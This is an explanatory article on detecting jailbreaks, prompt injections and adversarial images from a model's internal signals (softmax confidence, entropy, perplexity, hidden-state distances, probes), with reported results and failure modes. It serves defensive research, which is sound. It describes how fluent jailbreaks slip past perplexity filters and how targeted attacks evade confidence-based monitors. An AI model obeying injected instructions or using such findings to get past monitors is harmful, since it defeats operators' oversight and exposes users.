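# Rejecting manipulated inputs by a model's internal confidence and activations: how it is done and how it fails

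## What it means to reject an input on a model's internal signals

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long vectors of numbers at every stage of processing and, at the end, a probability for every possible next piece. An internal detector uses some of these numbers, which the user never sees, to judge the input. If the numbers look wrong, the system around the model can refuse to answer, hold the request or send it for a closer check. Researchers developed the idea around 2016 in work on image classifiers and have since applied it to language models, where the inputs to catch are mostly prompts written to make the model break its rules.

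### From tokens to probabilities

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models (*Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

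Each layer does two things to a token's vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector on its own. Both steps add to the vector and neither replaces it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

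where $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$. This vector is the hidden state, also called the activation. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 100 tokens leaves behind about 13 million numbers. A detector has plenty to read, and most of it has nothing to do with manipulation.

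Attention only looks backwards, so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model makes its prediction there. It rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each candidate $i$ thereby gets a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

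$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Course slides from Stanford (2025) use the fragment "So long and thanks for all" as an example. The model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, here "the". In an invented case with only three possible words, whose logits are 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising the top logit from 5 to 7 increases the leading word's probability to 98%. The exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between logits, which is one reason a high probability is weaker evidence than it looks.

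A language model's prediction forms gradually across its layers. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, training a separate map for each layer that produces a next-token guess from that layer's hidden state. The model's final prediction already ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at 35% by roughly a fifth of the way through the layers. Information about the answer is therefore present long before the output layer, so anyone who builds a detector has to choose which layers to read.

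### Manipulated inputs

A manipulated input is a prompt or image that someone has altered or written to make a model err or break its rules. The classic form for images is the adversarial perturbation, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes as a small, deliberately worst-case change to an ordinary input that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard illustration, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too slight for people to see, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, so a check that rejects low-confidence inputs would miss the attack.

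Attackers usually manipulate language models with text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In a mild case, a user might ask a model that refuses to write insults for a scene in which a rude parrot insults its owner. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling the assistant to finish with a pancake recipe.

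In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace prompt injection to applications joining untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party. They call the injection direct when the user types the text, and indirect when the text arrives through an outside source that the attacker controls, as in the email case. A filter for dangerous topics would miss the pancake line, because its content is harmless and the problem is who is giving the order.

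### Score, threshold and action

Every internal detector computes a score (one number per input), compares it to a threshold, and takes an action if the score is above the threshold. For example, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps an ordinary image classifier and trains a second network, the verifier, to assess its predictions. The score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier outputs "gibbon" and the verifier gives gibbon a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9.

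The system rejects any image that scores above a threshold. The threshold for each predicted class is the 95th percentile of scores on held-out clean images, so about one clean image in twenty should be rejected. On new clean images, the system wrongly rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% across three datasets, close to the 5% target.

A system that rejects an input can refuse outright, defer (for instance, by asking the user what they meant), or escalate the input to a slower check or a person. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for a human. Because detectors sometimes flag honest users by mistake, the choice of action determines whether those users get no answer or perhaps just wait a few seconds longer.

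### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 manipulated ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If a detector flags 80 of 100 manipulated inputs and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 5%. Even with these decent rates, 50 of the 130 flagged inputs are harmless, and that share grows quickly as attacks become rarer.

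Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the AUROC can be read as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an attack with a harmless input, and the attack scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

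### The early image detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple score, the highest probability in the softmax output, and treated a low value as a reason to distrust the prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this score separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The probabilities themselves were far too high. Confidence averaged 80% on wrong answers, and a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% on pure random noise. But the method only needs the ranking to be right, and real digits tended to score even higher, so it still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

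They aimed to detect ordinary errors and inputs from outside the training distribution, and dealt with adversarial images in separate work. In their tests on text, a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* gave an AUROC of 0.80 for picking out words from tweets, but only 0.61 for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. Even so, the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the baseline as hard to beat five years later.

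Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, went after attacks directly. Their starting point was geometric. Real images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible images, and a perturbation that changes the model's answer without changing what the picture shows should push the image off that region. They built two scores on this assumption:

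- **Density.** How close the image's last hidden state lies to those of training images of the class that the model predicted.
- **Uncertainty.** How much the output varies over 50 runs, with a random part of the network switched off each time.

A simple classifier using the two reached AUROCs of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers. Its harmless examples included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from random changes to the pixels.

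Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced density with a distance. They computed the average hidden state $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, that records how hidden states usually spread. An input with hidden state $f(x)$ then gets the confidence score

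$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

which is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It measures distance in units of normal variation. A shift of 3 along a direction where hidden states typically vary by 3 counts as a distance of 1, and the same shift along a direction where they vary by 0.5 counts as 6.

With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the unusual images, the softmax baseline caught only 32% of the house numbers at a 5% FPR, which is poor detection despite an AUROC of 0.90. (Lee and colleagues count normal images as the positives, so they report this as a true-negative rate.) The plain Mahalanobis score caught 55%. A fuller version, which combined several layers and adjusted the input first, caught 96% when tuned on a sample of house numbers and 76% when tuned on adversarial images instead. Against four kinds of adversarial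 attack, this version's AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.999, though it dropped to 0.78 on one of them when the tuning data included only the simplest attack.

The detectors all rely on the assumption that manipulation leaves a trace inside the model even when the input looks normal from outside. These results supported that assumption for attackers who ignored the detector. But when Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks directly at softmax and Mahalanobis scores, 97% to 100% of the successful attacks evaded detection.

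### Unsure, unusual or harmful

People also use a single score to decide whether the model is unsure of its answer, whether the input is unusual, and whether the request is harmful. These questions often have different answers for the same input, which is a problem even without an attacker.

Feinman and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10 that kept changing the image well past the point where the classifier first went wrong. Compared with the originals, uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of these images, so the model appeared surer by that measure, while density fell for 98.8%. The usual rule of rejecting inputs with high uncertainty would have accepted nearly all of them, but rejecting those with low density had a good chance of catching them. When a version of the attack stopped as soon as the classifier erred, uncertainty rose for 83% of images and density fell for 76%, so the two scores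 roughly agreed.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, turn this into a general objection. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane has the features that separate the two animals. Conversely, a classifier is unsure how to label photographs that show several objects, even though they come from the same collection as its training data. Softmax-type scores separated such photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs from two other datasets, uncertainty scores at a 5% FPR detected fewer than 5% of the pairs from one and fewer than 8% from the other.

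Scores based on hidden states have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance, because the training task hadn't required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. An input can be new to a model and still produce hidden states similar to familiar ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, similarly criticizes confusing ambiguity within a domain with doubt about whether an input belongs to it. The scores can still be useful, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline did separate many foreign inputs, but success on one pair of datasets is weak evidence of success on another.

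A language model is often unsure of its next words even when nothing is wrong with the prompt. Asked to name a number between one and ten, for example, it may spread its probability over several good answers. An input can also be unusual but harmless, such as a shopping list in Morse code. A request for help with stealing a car is harmful even when it is written in ordinary English and the model is quite sure that its next words are a refusal.

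*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) builds this last distinction into its detector, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to the hidden states of prompts. The detector treats both harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones as legitimate input, and flags only prompts that lie far from both. It is meant to detect manipulation, and leaves ordinary harmful requests for the model itself to refuse.

Detecting harm directly requires a different kind of score, built from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. This score usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes are nearly as accurate as strong text classifiers and raise few false alarms. It also reports that probes and text classifiers make unrelated mistakes, so a system that runs both can catch harmful material that either would miss alone. A harm probe could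 still accept the email with the pancake recipe, since nothing in it is harmful, and a detector for unusual input could reject the Morse code shopping list.

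## Scores from the model's confidence in the next word

A score based on next-word probabilities doesn't need labelled examples, as a probe does, because the model already computes those probabilities for every prompt. The detector only has to reduce them to one number, usually a maximum probability, an entropy or a perplexity.

### Maximum probability, entropy and perplexity

Suppose a model is given the text "She poured the milk into the" and only four words can come next. It gives "cup" a probability of 1/2, "bowl" 1/4, "jug" 1/8 and "sink" 1/8.

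The maximum probability is $\max_i p_i$, here 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this score for images. It ignores every word below the top one, so it would still be 0.5 if "cup" and "bowl" had half each. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of the four words' probabilities is 1.21, using natural logarithms. If "cup" and "bowl" each had half the probability, it would be 0.69. Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability, and with four words it peaks at log 4, or 1.39, when all are equally likely.

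Perplexity also depends on which word actually comes next. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so "cup" would have a surprisal of 0.69 and "sink" 2.08. Perplexity averages the surprisal over a text of $n$ tokens and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is token number $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. If the two words of a text have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average surprisal is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely words.

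Entropy can be low even when the surprisal of the word that follows is high. If the model gives "cup" 97% and the other three words 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. If the text then continues with "sink", the surprisal is 4.6, because the model was confident in a different word.

A detector can take these scores from the answer or from the prompt, where the model also predicts each token from the ones before it. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the maximum probability of the answer's first token. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, two kinds of jailbreak produced lower first-token confidence than ordinary prompts, plausibly because a jailbreak leaves the model split between refusing and complying. To widen the gap, the method puts an affirmative instruction before the prompt and rescales the logits. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language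 Models* (2025) extends the idea to the first few tokens of the answer.

### Strange suffixes and fluent jailbreaks

Most work on filtering prompts began with perplexity. *Broken-Token* (2025) credits two filters to Jain and colleagues (2023). One compares the perplexity of the whole prompt to a threshold. The other, windowed perplexity, cuts the prompt into short chunks and scores each one, so that a short strange passage can be detected even in a long, otherwise ordinary request.

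For example, if the first 80 tokens of a 100-token prompt have an average surprisal of 2 and the last 20 have an average of 7, the average over the whole prompt is 3, a perplexity of about 20. The last 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of about 1,100.

Early automated jailbreaks often contain strings of tokens that rarely follow one another. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), for example, searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request, and the search doesn't require the string to resemble language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

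However, jailbreaks don't need strange tokens. People who write them by hand use ordinary sentences about characters and hypothetical situations, and later attack software is also designed to produce readable text. The manipulation is in what the sentences mean, and each word is about as predictable as in any other text. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models. Their perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), windowed perplexity was perfect on one suffix attack for three of four models, but its mean AUROC over twelve attack families was only 0.52 to 0.60.

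Manipulated text can even be more fluent than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tests documents that an attacker plants among the material a model looks up before answering. Perplexity separated planted from clean documents with an AUROC of 0.55 on one set of questions and 0.76 on another. On financial questions the AUROC was 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. An operator could flag unusually fluent text instead, but would then reject some of the most reliable clean documents.

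### Watching for a sustained rise in entropy

A fluent suffix may still be detectable from its entropy. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) suggests that attack software has more words to choose from without producing gibberish where the model considers many next words plausible. A suffix could therefore contain no surprising word and still have a long stretch of high entropy. The paper's detector uses five steps to look for such a stretch.

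1. **Baseline.** The detector records the model's entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation.
2. **Centre and spread.** It takes the median of these entropies, $\hat\mu$, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from $\hat\mu$. Multiplying that deviation by 1.4826 gives the spread $\hat\sigma$. The constant makes the result match a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.
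3. **Standardised stream.** Each token of the user's message gets the value $Z_t = (H_t - \hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$, its entropy in units of normal variation.
4. **Change statistic.** The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, $W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$, starting from $W_0 = 0$. The main tests set the allowance $k$ to 0.
5. **Alarm.** When $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, the detector flags the prompt. It places the start of the suffix just after the last token at which the total was zero.

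Suppose the system prompt has a median entropy of 2.0 and a median absolute deviation of 0.5. The spread is 1.4826 × 0.5, or 0.741. A user token with an entropy of 3.5 is 1.5 above the median, or about 2.0 standard units (1.5/0.741). This is token 5 in the invented stream below, where the threshold is 6.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_t$ | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
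| $W_t$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.5 |

The alarm goes off at token 7, and the estimated start of the suffix is token 4. It goes off because four tokens in a row are high, though none is remarkable on its own. A single spike to 3.0 followed by ordinary tokens would not set it off.

A harmless message whose entropy averages only 0.1 units above the baseline would also make the running total drift towards 6 after about 60 tokens. Raising the allowance $k$ stops this drift, but setting it to 0.5 made the detector worse on all six models tested, and worse than windowed perplexity on two of them.

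Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a deliberately hard test. For each model, they used 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack programs, most designed to write readable text. They also used 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. Perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

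They report F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity got exactly these scores on every model, so 0.67 is a sensible baseline for the F1 scores below. The scores for windowed perplexity use the best window size for each model.

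| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | Entropy change detector, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

The improvement is real but uneven, and four of the six models date from 2023. The detector located the suffix well. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and in all of these the alarm went off inside the suffix, never before it. The other 20% were harmless prompts. With windowed perplexity, the alarm was entirely inside the suffix in only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts, depending on the window size.

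Entropy matters less than adding up weak evidence along the prompt. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with surprisal in the same procedure on Llama-2-7B, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Scoring single tokens without accumulation gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

There are two further reasons for caution. The method trains no model, but in these tests the researchers chose the threshold $h$ using labelled attacks. When they left one attack program out and tested on it afterwards, the advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared: F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51. (Both are low partly because each test pits a single program's attacks against all the harmless prompts.)

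False alarms are also frequent. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the entropy detector caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless prompts, far too many for most products. Windowed perplexity caught 82% of attacks and flagged 37% of harmless prompts. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with three times the perplexity of the attacks and reset the thresholds, windowed perplexity flagged 99% of the harmless prompts and the entropy detector flagged 18%. An operator whose users write in many languages or paste in technical documents might care more about this difference than about the F1 scores.

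The entropy detector also scored higher than the single-pass detector that reads the first answer tokens, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.78 on one set of Llama-2-7B prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues present this only as a supporting comparison. All their attacks are suffixes added to a user's message, and they leave manipulated openings and instructions hidden in documents to later work.

### Entropy at intermediate layers

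The scores so far use the model's final prediction. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, compute entropy partway through the network with the logit lens. This technique multiplies a token's hidden state at some layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. Softmax then gives a rough next-word prediction for that layer, and the entropy is computed from that prediction. The logit lens needs no training, but it can distort what the layer holds. A related method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer.

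Repeating this for every token gives a sequence of entropies at each layer. Nikolenko and colleagues compared simple summaries of the sequence, such as its mean and maximum, with measures of its trend. One trend measure is the share of steps between consecutive tokens in which entropy moves in a chosen direction. Another is Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, over all pairs of tokens, divided by the total number of pairs. For the entropies 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 1.9, two of the three steps go down. One pair rises and five fall, so $\tau$ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

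The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, with three collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones. About 69% of the way through the layers, the share-of-steps score had a mean AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Kendall's $\tau$ varied less between models, and its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three. At the last layer, its AUROC fell to 0.72 on Llama and 0.46 on Gemma but hardly changed on Qwen. Mean entropy was erratic at the 69% depth. On one pair of datasets, its AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma.

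Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the trend and in the middle of the network. That conclusion seems too strong for two of the three models. In their full tables, the plain mean at the last layer has an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. These scores are not far below the best trend score, and the mean is simpler to compute.

It is also unclear what the score detects. The harmful collections consist mostly of direct requests with little of the disguise typical of jailbreaks, and the researchers didn't check whether any of them got a harmful answer. Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the direction has to be learned for each model. When the researchers replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, the share-of-steps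 AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma.

Those values are below 0.5, so the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful requests. The detector seems to respond to how a request is phrased or what it is about. A comparison with prompt length or perplexity might have shown how much of the 0.94 comes from such differences, but Nikolenko and colleagues leave it for future work. They call their method a diagnostic rather than a finished detector, which seems right.

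### Uncertainty under misleading text

Some manipulations aim to make the model give a wrong answer to an honest question. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who intercepts a user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and adds text to it. They tested three kinds of added text on seven models: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, and an unrelated statement taken from another question. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without the added text.

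The instruction worked about 55% of the time, the false statement 43% and the unrelated statement 26%. The table shows the average entropy of the answers for four of the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with the share of correct answers in brackets. The researchers computed entropy from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

| Model | Nothing added | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
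|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 (65%) | 0.12 (93%) | 0.15 (94%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (75%) | 0.33 (61%) | 0.48 (82%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (28%) | 0.22 (36%) | 0.25 (71%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (57%) | 0.19 (31%) | 0.28 (76%) |

The instruction raised uncertainty a lot, but the false statement barely changed it, even where accuracy fell sharply. On Phi-3.5-mini, the false statement cut accuracy to 31%, yet average entropy was slightly lower than with no attack. This is probably because a model that has to invent a wrong answer has many to choose from, whereas a false statement gives it a specific one to repeat.

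The wording of an instruction also affects entropy. When Fastowski and colleagues asked for an "alternative" answer instead of a wrong one, entropy rose less on GPT-4o, to 0.67. On Llama-2-13B it fell to 0.11, below the level without an attack, although accuracy dropped to 57%.

They then trained classifiers on the entropy, perplexity and average token probability of the answers. Classifiers built for one known kind of attack had average AUROCs of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated statement. A classifier for all three together had an AUROC of only 0.59. An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so 0.59 is the more realistic figure.

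Even the higher numbers may overstate how well the method works. All the unattacked examples were questions that the model could answer correctly, while the attacked examples included many wrong answers. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers. Models also make mistakes when nobody is interfering, and a detector of this kind could flag those as attacks. Such a flag might still be a useful warning to the user, but it wouldn't be evidence of manipulation.

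A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The multiple-choice questions came with either a misleading caption or the opening of a mistaken line of reasoning. The researchers measured the entropy over the answer letters and the probability of the correct letter.

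In two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the mistaken reasoning pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero while entropy changed only moderately. This can happen because entropy measures how concentrated the probability is, regardless of which answer is correct. For example, if a model gives 91% to the correct letter and 3% to each of three others, the entropy is 0.40, and it stays at 0.40 if the 91% moves to a wrong letter and the correct one gets 3%.

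Misleading text raised entropy on average in these experiments, but entropy was highest when Zhao and colleagues had the models skip their reasoning and answer at once, a harmless change that usually shifted accuracy by less than two percentage points. A threshold low enough to catch the misleading captions could therefore also flag requests from people who just want a quick answer.

Entropy on the clean question was also a weak predictor of whether a misleading caption would later succeed, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.71 across the five models. The probability of the correct letter was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.64 to 0.73, but a detector can't use it without knowing the answer. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers steadily lowered the models' entropy, so an operator would probably have to reset the threshold after each round of training.

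### What confidence alone can catch

Confidence scores are a reasonable defence against suffixes that software generated without regard for readability. Adding up entropy or surprisal along the prompt also catches some readable suffixes, but it raises many false alarms. Uncertainty in the model's answer can also reveal instructions that allow many possible replies, such as an order to answer wrongly.

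These scores are unlikely to catch a role-play jailbreak in ordinary English, or a false sentence that supplies the model's answer. They probably miss prompt injections too. The line in the email that asks for a pancake recipe may cause a brief jump in surprisal, but so may any ordinary change of subject in an email.

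## Scores from hidden states, gradients and trained probes

A model's hidden states contain far more information than the next-word probabilities computed from them, including some about the request in the prompt.

A model computes its hidden states anyway to produce an answer, so a detector can reuse them, whereas a separate guard model (a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe) has to process every prompt from scratch. Attackers can also change the wording of a request more easily than its purpose. If hidden states reflect the purpose, a detector built on plain harmful requests could catch disguised ones too. And because the large model has already interpreted the text in producing its hidden states, a classifier with a few thousand parameters may be enough to classify the request from them.

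### Distance from normal activations

The Mahalanobis distance used in image detectors needs one change for chat models. Because these models don't sort their inputs into classes, the detector compares each prompt with a single group of harmless prompts. It computes the mean and covariance of that group's hidden states at one layer, then scores a new prompt by the distance of its hidden state from the mean, again in units of normal variation.

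The covariance matrix matters because many of the numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together. Suppose two of them each have a standard deviation of 1 across harmless prompts and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that raises both by 1 from their means has a distance of 1.03. A prompt that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a distance of 4.47, although both shifts have the same Euclidean length. The second distance is larger because harmless prompts rarely shift these two numbers in opposite directions.

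This score requires no examples of attacks but many harmless prompts. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a covariance matrix estimated from 4,096 prompts or fewer has no inverse, so an operator with less data has to simplify the matrix, for example by ignoring the correlations. With the full matrix, scoring a hidden state takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 7 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model to process a single token.

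*TrajGuard* (2026) computes the distance while the model writes its answer. At each step and each monitored layer, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and measures how far the average lies from a harmless reference distribution. A jailbreak that looked normal as a prompt might still become detectable once the answer turns harmful. Plots for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters compare the distances for harmless prompts, openly malicious prompts and jailbreaks, but they are qualitative and don't establish a detection rate.

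The choice of reference prompts determines what a detector treats as normal. *Revisiting JBShield* treats openly harmful requests as normal, but a detector whose reference prompts are all harmless could flag those requests too.

### Rank among reference prompts

Distances are hard to compare between layers because the norms of hidden states tend to grow from one layer to the next. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping only the order of the distances. Their detector, MTK, stores the last-token hidden states of 1,600 "anchor" prompts at every layer, 800 harmless and 800 malicious. None of the malicious anchors is a jailbreak, and 200 of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

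For a new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 anchors by distance at each layer and averages the positions of the $k$ nearest harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues write the result at layer $\ell$ as

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious anchors that lie closer to the prompt than its $j$-th nearest harmless anchor does.

Suppose $k$ is 3, and the first, second and third nearest harmless anchors have 0, 1 and 4 malicious anchors ahead of them. The harmless anchors are then at positions 1, 3 and 7 in the sorted list, and their average position is 11/3, or 3.67. The formula gives the same answer, 2 + 5/3. The minimum is 2, when no malicious anchors are ahead. Zhang and colleagues use $k = 10$, so their values can range from 5.5 to 805.5.

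Each prompt thus gets one number per layer. In an invented four-layer model, a harmless prompt might give 6, 6, 7, 6 and a jailbreak 6, 30, 140, 20. Zhang and colleagues expect this rise and fall because a jailbreak is a disguised harmful request. They tested this on prompts from AutoDAN, a program that writes readable jailbreaks. The prompts leaned more strongly towards the malicious anchors around layers 16 to 20, then shifted towards the harmless ones after about layer 22.

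MTK then uses an isolation forest to decide whether a list is abnormal. The forest learns only from the lists of harmless prompts. It picks a layer and a value at random, separates the lists above that value from those below, and repeats this until each list is alone. An odd list usually ends up alone after a few cuts, while a typical one takes longer to separate from its neighbours. The anomaly score is

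$$s = 2^{-E/c}$$

where $E$ is the average number of cuts over many random trees and $c$ is the average to expect for the sample size, about 11.6 for 512 lists. A list that is alone after 4 cuts scores 0.79, and one that takes 11.6 cuts scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use 500 trees with up to 512 lists in each.

The reported mean AUROC across ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94 on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, 0.95 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Vicuna-7B. The harmless test prompts came from real chatbot conversations and from OR-Bench. The lowest single result was 0.835, for a suffix attack called SAA on Vicuna.

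On Llama-2, they also set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on GCG attacks and on harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. MTK caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 2% of the OR-Bench prompts. HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with refusals, caught 83% and flagged 6%. GradSafe, which compares gradients, caught 71% and flagged 9%.

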